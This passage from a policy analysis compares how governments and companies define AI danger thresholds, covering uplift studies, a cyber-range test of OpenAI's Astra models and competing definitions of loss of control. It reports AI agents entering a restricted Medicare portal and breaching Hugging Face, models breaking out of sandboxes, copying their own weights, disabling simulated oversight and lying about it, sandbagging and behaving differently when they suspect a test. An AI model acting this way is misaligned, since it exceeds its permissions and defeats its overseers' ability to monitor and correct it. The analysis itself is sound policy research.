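The two studies are compatible, because a novice who can answer a hard question may still ruin a sample, just as help with four stages of an attack is no use to someone who cannot complete the fifth. But the difference in their results makes it harder to agree on a shared definition. A government that tested these models with computer problems would find large uplift, while one that tested them in a laboratory would find little or none. Computer tests are also much cheaper and quicker, so companies will be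 tempted to rely on them.

Earlier trials were smaller still. According to Gupta and colleagues, the research organisation RAND gave some of 15 teams only the internet and the rest the internet plus AI models from the summer of 2023, and found no significant difference in the quality of their plans. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic's trials did find notable uplift, which contributed to its decision to apply stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4.

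Some research that sounds like a measurement of uplift instead measures how often models answer harmful requests. In *Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models*, Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025) tested ten models and found rates from 2 to 96 percent, depending on the model and how it was asked. These results are useful for judging safeguards, but the study had no human participants and no baseline, so it can't show whether the answers would have made anyone more able to do harm.

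### A baseline that keeps rising

All three studies with human participants compared AI with an internet without AI. Researchers now have to create that baseline artificially. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools, including the summaries that search engines show above their results, but four of the 76 people in the internet group admitted to using AI occasionally for study.

A would-be attacker in 2026 can use last year's commercial models or download a free one, so a company measuring how much a new model helps has to decide whether to include these older models in the baseline. That choice decided the verdict in the earlier example of states A and B, where a new model raised volunteers' exam scores by 26 points compared with an internet search, but by only 2 points compared with a downloadable model.

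Critics of the second comparison object that it produces the "boiling frog" pattern Ziosi and colleagues warned about, in which measured uplift shrinks while people's actual ability to do harm keeps growing, and no company is held responsible for the total increase. OpenAI's baseline avoids this because it is fixed at 2021.

Defenders of the rising baseline can reply that a release decision should depend on what the release would change. If the company in the example withholds its new model, an attacker can still get 24 of the 26 points from the downloadable one. The company will have prevented very little and given up everything useful its model could have done.

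I find the reply convincing for downloadable models, but weaker for a competitor's model that runs only on the competitor's computers. The competitor can refuse requests, monitor users and withdraw the model. If those safeguards work, attackers can't use the model's full abilities, and the baseline shouldn't include them.

The reply also fails when several companies decide at once. Suppose five rivals are each about to release a model that would raise an untrained person's chance of success from 6 to 12 percent. Each expects the other four to go ahead, so it calculates that its own model would add nothing. All five release their models, and the chance doubles. Each calculation is correct given what the others do, but together the companies cause the whole increase. If they shared a fixed baseline and trusted one another to keep to it, each would see a rise that called for a decision.

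Comparing a model with the 2021 baseline shows how much protection society now needs, such as checks on orders of synthetic DNA, while comparing it with downloadable models shows how much one company can still prevent. A policy could require both numbers, so that a small increase over downloadable models would not hide a large increase since 2021.

The second number goes out of date quickly. In 2025, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which evaluates AI models, found that free downloadable models were 6 to 10 months behind the most advanced ones. AISI later found smaller gaps, but cautioned that downloadable models might take longer to match the most recent jumps in ability. If a rival's free model catches up within a year, a company that measures against free models could release in December the same model it had withheld in January.

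### Why cyberattacks are different

In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders need many of the same skills. A model that finds a flaw in a program can help a criminal exploit it or help the program's maker repair it. Software companies can then send the repair to millions of computers within days, whereas a vaccine can't reach millions of people that quickly.

There is good evidence that defenders benefit from AI. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the maintainers of Linux, a widely used operating system, had repaired more than a thousand flaws in its core in one month. Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. The case study *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes how the British government is also trying out frontier models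 for its own defence.

It is less clear whether defenders benefit as much as attackers. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued in September that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). A criminal can run an AI agent on a stranger's network without caring what it breaks, but a hospital's security staff have to keep the hospital running. At the time, software makers were releasing patches at record rates, and nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks.

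That changed within two months. In November, Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC had seen a marked increase since September in attacks that used AI. But the attackers exploited familiar weaknesses, and their tools gave them no ability that a typical attacker lacked. Many used cheap downloadable models. According to the NCSC, AI had given them speed, scale, persistence and lower costs.

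Neither measure of uplift would capture an increase in the number of attacks. Suppose a gang has a 1 percent chance of breaking into any one company, with or without AI. By hand, it can attack 500 companies a year and break into five. With AI agents, it can attack 10,000 and break into 100. Both formulas give an uplift of zero because the chance of success per attempt is the same, yet there are twenty times as many victims. A threshold for cyberattacks has to account for the cost and number of attempts as well as their difficulty.

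A cyberattack may kill people, for example by disabling a hospital or a power grid, but most of the damage is usually financial. A severity floor that counted only deaths would exclude nearly all of the damage. The wide gap between the financial floors in California's law and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework therefore matters more for cyberattacks than for weapons.

Testing, on the other hand, is easier than with weapons. Nobody may release a pathogen to see whether a plan works, but a tester can build a copy of a company network and let a model attack it. The model itself does the work, so there is no need to recruit novices. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity takes advantage of this. OpenAI lists two conditions, and a model has to meet only one of them:

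- Without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world critical systems and develop working ways to exploit them.
- Given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish.

Neither condition compares the model with other tools, so its rating can't fall just because competitors release stronger models. The drawback is that a model will still be rated Critical when everyone can download one just as good, and the rating will then be a poor guide to what releasing it would change.

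### The British test of December 2026

In September, OpenAI rated Astra as Critical, partly because the model had found unknown flaws in a well-protected web browser and operating system during tests and combined them into working attacks. OpenAI ran the tests itself, with help from experts.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, gives independent evidence of how both models performed on the institute's hardest cyber range, a simulated network on which people or AI models can practise attacks. AISI and the security firm SpecterOps spent five months designing, building and securing the range, called Zero Energy, and the NCSC reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, it had no weak route that the builders had planted for models to find.

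Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". No model had completed AISI's earlier simulation of a small, weakly defended company until April, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI.

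The conditions favoured the models in several ways. AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, so an ordinary user could not expect the same results. Nobody was defending the network during the attacks. A setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. All 23 successful runs were against the same network, so they show that the models can beat it reliably but give less evidence about how they would do against others.

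AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's view that both models meet the Critical threshold. This seems right for the second of OpenAI's conditions, which concerns a complete attack on a well-protected target. AISI wanted to see whether a model could find and exploit a path through such a network by itself (*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). The first condition refers to "many" real systems, so a test on one simulated network can't show whether a model meets it. But a model needs to meet only one condition, and OpenAI had separate evidence on the first.

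*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, suggests that models can still become more capable after reaching the top rating. It compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on attacks against real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra's success rate was 63 percent on the easy challenges and 39 percent on the hard ones, compared with 14 and 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the highest category, "Elite". Two governments that agreed to restrict models of "critical" cyber ability could therefore disagree about GPT-6 Astra if one used OpenAI's definition and the other required a model to solve an Elite challenge.

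### What the Critical rating changed

OpenAI began tightening security around Astra in August, when it could not yet rule out the Critical level, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The rating confirmed in September did not prevent the model's release, but it affected who could use which abilities. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited set of organisations would get GPT-6 Astra first, with paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers to follow within days. OpenAI reserved the most advanced cyber functions for a small group of testers and planned to extend them later to more people who work on defence.

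Everyone else got a model trained to refuse more requests. In OpenAI's tests with requests designed to get around its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 percent, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still failed to refuse about one in twelve. If an attacker made ten such requests, and each independently had that chance of getting through, at least one would get through about 59 percent of the time. OpenAI also monitors conversations and can stop a task partway, so an attacker who gets one answer may still be unable to complete an attack.

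These limits have a drawback that has no close equivalent with biological weapons. OpenAI has acknowledged that they would also block some legitimate work by businesses and public agencies trying to repair their own systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). While a hospital waits for approval, attackers using other models can still exploit the flaws in its systems. Giving vetted defenders access first is a reasonable compromise, but it means OpenAI decides who counts as a defender, including in countries whose governments regard each other as attackers.

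OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra the same rating when it launched the model in November. After AISI published its results, the NCSC told organisations to reassess their resilience immediately. AISI expects to test other companies' frontier models in future.

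## What counts as losing control of an AI system?

Lawmakers, scientists and companies worry about losing control of AI, but they mean different things by it. Some definitions require a loss of control that people can almost never reverse, while others seem to include a program disobeying a single instruction. Nobody can safely test for the outcome, so companies test for abilities that might lead to it. In 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government website, which was a loss of control under some of these definitions but fell far short of one under others.

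### The definitions side by side

Bengio and colleagues limit loss of control to scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". Europe's Code of Practice, whose text appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety and Security Chapter*, covers people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

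In California's SB 53, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, the definition of catastrophic risk refers to a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user." The law also requires developers to report incidents of "loss of control," a term it doesn't define. China's Framework 2.0 describes an AI that might one day copy itself and compete with humans for control. It also uses "loss of control" for weapons knowledge that gets into the wrong hands. Company policies mostly describe what a model can do.

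| Text | Its words | Must the loss last? | Must anyone be harmed? | Must the AI act against people's wishes? | Ability or event? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report 2026 | "extremely costly or impossible" to regain control | Yes, or be very hard to reverse | No minimum | No | Event |
| EU Code of Practice | "reliably direct, modify, or shut down" | No | No | No | People's ability to control the model |
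| SB 53, catastrophic risk | "evading the control" | No | More than 50 people, or over $1 billion | Yes | Event that might happen |
| SB 53, reportable incident | "loss of control" | No | At least one person | Unclear | Event that has happened |
| China's Framework 2.0 | "loss-of-control AI risks" | Unclear | No minimum | Yes | Event that might happen |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | "undermine human control" | No | Harm described only in words | The model must be able to | Ability |
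| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | "AI self-improvement" | No | Thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars | No | Ability |

### How long, and how much harm

The International AI Safety Report's definition has changed since its first edition. In 2025 it required "no clear path to regaining control", a phrase that *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* still uses. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, pointed out that it was unclear whether this covered a system that people could bring back under control only with great difficulty and expense. The 2026 wording does cover such a system.

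*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its emergency planning on whether regaining control would be "extremely costly" or "impossible", presumably because responders can still do something in the first case. It also distinguishes permanent loss of control from extinction, since people who could never regain control might die out or might live on with little say in what happens to them.

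Suppose a model copied itself onto rented servers in several countries, and its developer spent six weeks and $400 million finding and deleting the copies. Nobody was hurt. Under the European definition, this was a loss of control, because for six weeks nobody could reliably shut the model down. Under the International AI Safety Report's definition, the answer depends on whether $400 million is "extremely costly", which it might be for a start-up but not for Google. Under SB 53, the developer would have nothing to report unless the model had also deceived the developer in a way that showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

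If somebody had been injured, a Californian court might have to decide what "loss of control" means, and it would get little help from how other industries use the phrase. Stix and colleagues found that it can mean an aircraft or car leaving its intended path, a leak of personal data, or a missing radioactive source.

Stix and colleagues propose a scale with three degrees instead of a single definition. A "deviation" does some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is as severe and permanent as an event can be, such as human extinction. The boundary between the first two is about $1.4 billion in economic damage. This is the $1 billion figure that a 2011 American assessment of threats to the nation used for cyberattacks on data, adjusted for inflation.

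They reviewed 130 works to see where published scenarios fall on this scale, and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four leading definitions. Only 12 were concrete enough to estimate a cost. The lowest estimate was about $30 billion, more than twenty times the boundary, and four of the 12 scenarios ended in extinction. So none of the 12 helps an official recognise a small failure, the kind most likely to happen first.

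The scale is supposed to measure both severity and persistence, but Stix and colleagues used the same dollar estimate for both. A program that nobody could remove from the world's computers, but which did almost no damage, would therefore score low on persistence as well as severity.

### Disobedience or poor oversight

SB 53 and Framework 2.0 both describe an AI that works against people. A definition from the research organisation RAND, which Stix and colleagues quote, requires only that human oversight "fails to adequately constrain" an autonomous system, so an operator's carelessness would be enough to meet it.

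A US Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal has a broader definition, which includes a system that "operates beyond the scope intended by human designers or operators". Read literally, this covers a railway company's chatbot that was set up to answer questions about train times but writes a customer a poem. The bill mentions behaviour "harmful to humanity", but apparently only in the last item on its list.

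Some safety engineers define the term just as broadly, for a better reason. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies a method of accident analysis to AI, in which control has failed whenever a system operates outside its safety constraints, whatever the cause. Engineers who want to prevent accidents should look at every such failure, but diplomats who used the same definition would have to discuss thousands of them.

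*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) criticizes much of the existing work for never explaining what control is, and argues that people can lose control without any AI gaining it. Thousands of AI trading agents could each obey their owners, yet their combined sales could bring a country's payment system to a halt. The central bank would be unable to stop them, even though no agent had taken charge. The damage could be enormous, but SB 53's word "evading" doesn't fit this case.

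People might also give up control gradually, by relying on AI for more and more decisions. The Singapore Consensus includes this passive loss of control. Bengio and colleagues discuss it separately, under risks to human autonomy, and use "loss of control" mainly for AI systems that actively undermine oversight. The July essay in the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal was closer to the Singapore view, because it expressed concern for human judgement.

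The words "developer or user" in SB 53 raise a further problem, because developers and users often want different things. If a criminal persuades a model to get around its developer's safeguards, the model evades its developer's control by following its user's instructions. Read literally, this meets the condition, so what most people would call misuse counts as AI escaping control. The lawmakers probably didn't intend this reading, but a prosecutor could argue for it.

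### Abilities that stand in for the outcome

Companies have mostly avoided these questions by looking at what AI systems can do. Bengio and colleagues list the dangers covered by 12 company frameworks, mostly in versions published by 2025. Only xAI and the South Korean company Naver named loss of control itself. Seven others covered an ability that might lead to it, such as automating AI research. Meta, NVIDIA and Cohere covered neither, though Meta has since added loss of control.

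A test that caused a real loss of control would be the disaster testers want to prevent, so they measure safer proxies and argue that these are connected to loss of control. Three proxies are especially common, and people dispute the connection for each.

**Autonomous replication** is a model's ability to copy itself to new hardware and keep running there. Testers split this into steps, such as obtaining computing power, and count how often the model succeeds at each. In 2025, AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7. Both did well at obtaining computing power, but their results on other steps varied more. In a separate laboratory study, a model was told that certain files were its own code and weights, and it copied them to new servers when it had the opportunity.

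In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that models still could not reliably complete some key steps, such as passing the identity checks for a cloud computing account. That judgement is quickly becoming outdated. They also reported that the length of task an AI agent can handle alone had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, it would have reached about 2.7 times its February level by December.

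A model could escape control without copying itself, since it could do damage from its developer's own servers, where it already has computing power and access. A model that does copy itself may still not escape, because the copy needs hardware and someone to pay for it, and the hardware's owner can usually switch the copy off. The European Code defines "(self-)exfiltration" as a transfer of weights "by the model itself and/or an unauthorised actor". This makes the evidence harder to interpret, because a company could report a foreign spy's theft and a model's escape under the same heading.

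**Deception of overseers** is a more direct proxy, because people can't correct a system that misleads them about what it is doing. The Code and the International AI Safety Report define deception in nearly the same words, as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others. Neither definition requires an intention to mislead, so testers don't have to settle whether a model has intentions. But both definitions also cover a chatbot that keeps giving the wrong date for a battle, even though its overseers haven't lost control of it.

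In laboratory tests that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers gave models a goal and told them to achieve it "at all costs". Some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements when questioned about it. Because the instruction encouraged ruthlessness, the tests show that models can behave this way, but not how often they would in ordinary use. Since SB 53 exempts deception in such tests, developers in California don't have to report the clearest evidence for this proxy.

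**Automated AI research** means AI doing the work of AI researchers. A company can measure the share of research tasks that models complete, or how much faster the whole company makes progress, as OpenAI does in its Critical threshold for self-improvement. The fear is that AI systems will design their successors faster than people can check them. This proxy measures how little time people may have to notice a mistake, not whether they have lost control. A laboratory could automate nearly all its research and still require a person to approve each new training run, and a laboratory that automates none of its research could still lose control of a model through bad security.

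All three proxies cover at most part of what Bengio and colleagues think a loss of control would require. A system would need the abilities to undermine control, a tendency to use them, and a setting that gave it the chance. A model with access to cloud computing infrastructure has opportunities to copy itself that a customer service chatbot lacks, even if both run on the same weights. Bengio and colleagues add that abilities may combine in ways researchers don't yet understand, so a model could stay below the threshold for each ability and still be dangerous.

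### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI research model working on a question about the cost of public healthcare entered a restricted part of a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The portal also offers statistics that anyone can download, and the model obtained "public and non-public files", according to iTnews' *Australian Medicare data portal "infiltrated" by OpenAI agent*. OpenAI told the responsible agency, Services Australia, about the access on 10 September, EconoTimes reported in *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access*.

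OpenAI and the Australian government disagree about how serious this was. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) reports that OpenAI described the material as aggregate health statistics and internal file names. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the event a "hack" and alleged that the model had also written files to an internal server. OpenAI's published account did not confirm that allegation. Neither side had found evidence that the model reached patients' records. Open Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Breached Australian Government Medicare Portal, Accessed Non-Public Data* reports that Albanese expressed "extreme concern" to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and that the Australian government ordered a forensic investigation.

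Under the International AI Safety Report's definition, this was not a loss of control. Neither side's account suggests that OpenAI had trouble stopping the model.

The European definition is harder to apply. If OpenAI hadn't wanted the model to go past the portal's restrictions, it was failing at that moment to "reliably direct" the model. Stix and colleagues read the Code this way in a similar case, in which a coding agent wiped a company's production database after the user told it to change nothing. They think such events arguably count under the Code but not under the International AI Safety Report's definition, because people could easily regain control. The Senate bill would count both events too, if each model had gone beyond what its operators intended.

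SB 53 leads to the opposite conclusion. Nobody was hurt, and nothing suggests damage close to $1 billion, so the event was neither a reportable loss of control nor a catastrophe. It could still be reportable if the model deceived OpenAI, but neither side has alleged that. California requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from models they use only internally, including risks from models that circumvent oversight. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, developers must send the state a confidential summary of those assessments every three months or on another reasonable schedule. An event like this might therefore appear in a summary, but nobody would have to tell the country where it happened.

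If the portal had belonged to a European agency, the Code's five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach might have mattered more than its definition of loss of control. Under that rule, officials would have to decide whether the breach was serious, which they have more experience doing, rather than whether the model was out of control.

### The sandbox tests

Anthropic has tried to measure how often its models go beyond their limits. It put them in a sandbox, an isolated environment for running software safely, which it had deliberately weakened. The test recorded how often a model used credentials or files from outside. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives the rates:

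| Model | Scenarios in which it used outside credentials or files |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

None of these results counts as a loss of control as Bengio and colleagues define it, because Anthropic could stop the test at any time. SB 53 would not require a report, because this was a test and nobody was injured. Under the Code, the results are evidence about a risk that the company has to assess.

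More fundamentally, the definitions are hard to apply because they treat loss of control as a yes-or-no question, while the test produces a rate. Mythos 5.2 stayed within its limits in about 97 of every 100 scenarios. If a company gave such a model 10,000 similar tasks a day, and the rate held outside the test, it would cross its limits about 310 times a day. Applying the European definition requires a number for "reliably", and the Code doesn't include one.

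### When the model suspects a test

The fall from 39 percent to 3.1 percent probably reflects some real improvement, but Mythos 5.2 may also have behaved differently because it suspected it was being tested. It voiced this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version it tested considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it behaves as people intend) in 96 percent of cases.

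To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a model crosses its limits in 39 percent of the scenarios it believes are real, and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 92 percent of scenarios, its measured rate will be 8 percent of 39 percent, or about 3.1 percent. The model would look more than twelve times safer than its predecessor without having become any safer in real use. There is no evidence that this happened with Mythos 5.2, and a model can consider that it might be in a test without acting differently, but the test result alone can't rule out the possibility.

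Tests of ability have the same problem, because models can deliberately underperform on them (known as sandbagging). Bengio and colleagues describe experiments in which models scored lower than usual on dangerous-capability tests after learning that a high score would lead to restrictions. The European Code tells companies to design their evaluations to minimise sandbagging, which they can do only if they can detect it.

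A threshold may make the problem worse. If a company can't release a model that breaks its limits in more than 5 percent of scenarios, it has a strong reason to train the model until it passes. Bengio and colleagues warn that penalising unwanted behaviour in training can teach a model to evade monitoring instead of doing what people intended. A rival government that saw only the final score couldn't tell which of these the model had learned. The government would learn more from how the model behaved in real use, but by then the model might already have done harm.

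### Does it belong in an agreement?

Some experts think loss of control is too speculative for an international agreement. They argue that AI will never gain the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The Singapore Consensus takes the risk seriously, but even it describes the evidence as concerning "specific component capabilities", not the ability of current systems to cause a full loss of control. There is no agreed threshold for loss of control, and MacCarthy and Schonander left it off their short list of topics for the United States and China.

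Stix and colleagues also worry about "crying wolf". If officials use the term "loss of control" for every misbehaving chatbot, people may stop believing warnings about serious cases.

Defenders reply that evidence has been accumulating. Bengio, the lead author of the International AI Safety Report, said in Transformer's interview *Yoshua Bengio* that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year". By February 2026 there were early signs of models deceiving, cheating and recognising tests. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, the Institute for Security and Technology rejects the comparison with science fiction and expects control to slip away gradually, which would give people a chance to notice and step in. The institute's graded scale ends at Level 5, where corrective measures no longer work. In *An AI Loss of Control “Warning Shot”* (2026), the institute defines loss of control by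 whether an operator can still "prevent or constrain undesired outcomes".

What happened to the Medicare portal can reasonably be described as an ordinary security breach, and a sceptic could say that existing rules on computer intrusion can handle it. But those rules usually depend on finding a person who meant to break in. If nobody at OpenAI had told the model to do so, calling the event a security breach doesn't fully describe what happened there.

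The case for including loss of control is that a government gains nothing from a system that obeys nobody, whereas it may want cyber weapons for itself while denying them to others. An American model that escaped its developer could attack American hospitals as easily as Chinese ones. Scientists from several countries use similar wording for the risk. Experts who met in Shanghai in 2025 signed a statement about AI systems that operate "outside of anyone's control", and Bengio and colleagues use much the same phrase. Xi Jinping has also spoken of the risk, although it is unclear what he meant.

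Sceptics reply that rivals who fear the same outcome may not all want the precautions against it. The most obvious precautions are to slow down automated AI research and give AI systems less freedom to act, but companies and governments are trying to get ahead in both areas. Each government may also trust its own engineers and worry only about the other side's. And not everyone wants to keep control. The Singapore Consensus notes that people could deliberately cause a loss of control by releasing highly autonomous systems, and Bengio and colleagues mention people who might want to free AI systems for ethical reasons.

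Defenders can concede that these conflicts are real and still look for commitments that require little sacrifice from either side. Stix and colleagues suggest starting with an AI system's permissions. They recommend giving it only those it needs for its task, and being especially careful in settings such as power grids, the military and AI research. For instance, two governments could agree that no AI system may change its own access rights to power grid controls without a person's approval. They would not have to agree on how likely a takeover is, or trust a model's behaviour in a test. But each would have to trust the other's account of the permissions in its power stations, because neither is likely to let the other inspect them.

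## Do any shared thresholds exist that can be applied in practice?

American, European and Chinese authorities name many of the same dangers, and three American states use the same minimum number of casualties as a threshold. But no rival governments or companies have publicly agreed on a test for when a model has become too dangerous. The closest they have come is testing the same models side by side, which has proved hard even for close allies.

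### Three events under four sets of rules

The differences are easiest to see in particular cases. Here are three invented ones, all involving models large enough for the laws to cover:

- A man who has taken one college course in biology gets a model's help with a biological attack, which kills 60 people.
- An AI agent breaks out of its test environment and runs on its developer's other servers for nine hours before staff stop it. It harms nobody and copies no weights.
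- A criminal gives a model one instruction and leaves it to carry out a cyberattack on a shipping company. The attack costs $3 billion, mostly in lost business, and kills nobody.

| | California's SB 53 | EU rules | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | China's Framework 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological attack, 60 deaths | Catastrophic if the model gave "expert-level" help | A listed systemic risk, with no minimum number of deaths | Too few deaths for "severe harm", but the model may be rated High | A listed danger, grade unclear |
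| Escaped agent, no harm | Not reportable, unless the agent also deceived its developer | Arguably loss of control, reportable only as a serious breach | No threshold for such an event | A listed flaw, grade unclear |
| Cyberattack, $3 billion | Catastrophic if enough of the loss is "property" | A listed systemic risk if the attack was sophisticated | Loss too small for "severe harm", but the model may be rated High or Critical | A listed danger, grade unclear |

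The biological attack exceeds California's threshold by ten deaths. It would have met the threshold New York first passed, 100 deaths or serious injuries, only if at least 40 survivors were seriously injured. The dispute in California would be over whether the model's help was "expert-level", and whether the man could have found much the same information in public sources. Europe's Code of Practice covers models that significantly lower the barriers to such an attack, regardless of the number of deaths, so the dispute there would be over what counts as "significantly". The developer would have to report within 10 days even if only one person had died.

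Sixty deaths would be far too few to count as "severe harm" under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, though enough to qualify under its newer Frontier Governance Framework. A successful attack by a near-beginner would still be strong evidence that the model had reached the High threshold.

The framework lists weapons knowledge as a danger. A Chinese official applying it would grade a system partly by how widely it is used, but not by the death toll. A chatbot with 100 million users might get a higher grade than a specialist tool with 200 users, even if each had helped with the same attack.

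The texts differ more on the escaped agent. SB 53 requires a report on loss of control only if somebody dies or is injured. The escape arguably meets the European definition of loss of control, since staff could not "reliably direct" the agent for nine hours. But the Code requires a report only if the escape was a serious cybersecurity breach, and one that stayed within the developer's own network might be only a near miss.

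OpenAI's Preparedness Framework places the ability to replicate and resist shutdown in a "Research Category," which has no High or Critical threshold. OpenAI's newer policy has tiers for loss of control, but the company calls most of them exploratory. A model reaches the middle tier only if it can reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods. An agent that staff caught after nine hours has not shown that it can. China's framework lists such escapes as flaws in the technology but does not indicate how serious one would be.

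In California, whether the cyberattack counts may depend on how its losses are classified. According to Gluck's *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, both tangible and intangible property count towards the $1 billion threshold. A wiped database would probably qualify, but three weeks of missed sales might not. If $800 million of the loss was ruined data and equipment and $2.2 billion was lost business, the attack could fall below the threshold despite costing three times as much. OpenAI's newer policy uses the same figure but refers to "property damages or losses", which somebody could read as including the missed sales.

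The attack's $3 billion in damage is far below the Preparedness Framework's threshold. Even if "hundreds of billions" means only $200 billion, $3 billion is 1.5 percent of that. The model could still be rated High for running a whole attack on a reasonably well-protected target, or Critical if the target was hardened and the method new. In Europe, the Code's entry on cyber offence covers "sophisticated" attacks, so a crude attack that caused heavy losses is a borderline case. It would probably have to be reported anyway as serious harm to property, and the deadline would be two days if the shipping company counts as critical infrastructure.

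None of the three events counts without qualification under all four texts. The biological attack comes closest, because nobody disputes that this kind of harm counts.

### California has already faced the second case

OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 began much like the invented escape, except that the agents went on to break into another company. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California officials decided the breach did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, thinks Governor Newsom should have accepted his earlier, stricter bill. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI also asked the state to strengthen SB 53.

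On 16 November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI for public nuisance and for breaking the state's unfair competition law. *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents* (Mills, 2026) reports that the suit alleges at least 80 undisclosed loss-of-control incidents, including the Hugging Face breach. The attorney general therefore counts the breach as a loss of control, while SB 53 does not require a report of it. Bonta's office calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026).

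A court can decide a nuisance claim without asking whether the harm exceeded SB 53's thresholds of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The older laws are therefore more flexible than SB 53, but they are a poor basis for a shared threshold. A judge applies them to one company after the event, and competitors can't tell in advance what would make them liable.

The breach also showed that company thresholds based on a model's expected ability can fail when the forecast is wrong. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI now requires new monitoring during reinforcement learning for every model at least as capable as its Sol models. The monitoring is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes and adds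 about 20 percent to the computing cost. The rule is clear inside OpenAI, but a competitor could adopt it only after agreeing on how to tell whether its own model was as capable as Sol.

### What the parties share

Two parties may share a list of dangers, a minimum severity, a test, or a duty to respond in a certain way. Each gives a rival more to rely on than the one before it, but agreement doesn't weaken steadily from the first to the last.

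| What is shared | Who shares it | Where agreement ends |
|---|---|---|
| The same named risks | American states, the EU, China and most large companies, for CBRN weapons and cyberattacks | Loss of control, manipulation and political stability |
| The same severity floor | California, New York and Illinois, with OpenAI and xAI using the figures in policies written for California's law | The EU and China have no floor |
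| The same test | No rivals, as a binding rule | Companies choose their own tests and pass marks |
| The same required response | The three states and the EU, for publishing safety frameworks or summaries of them and reporting incidents | No common measurement obliges rivals to stop |

Lawmakers and companies broadly agree on which risks to name. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, compared nine texts: six state laws and bills, the European Code's safety chapter, the commitments companies made at a summit in Seoul, and a proposal by Anthropic. All the state texts covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and serious crimes that AI commits with little human control. Most also covered loss of control. In a table METR compiled in December 2025, eleven of twelve company policies covered biological weapons in some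 form. The exception was Cohere's, which dealt with malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs.

Agreement on a minimum level of harm is rarer. CSIS found that current US state legislation sets the minimum at between 50 and 100 deaths, or $1 billion in damage. Europe and China have no equivalent.

Tests are the weakest point. Gluck notes that neither California's nor New York's law requires developers to perform any specific test. New York could change this more easily because its regulators can write rules, while California relies on recommendations to its legislature. The tests that companies already run are also hard to compare. Gupta and colleagues cite a review that checked model reports against a common standard for describing chemical and biological tests and found that none met it.

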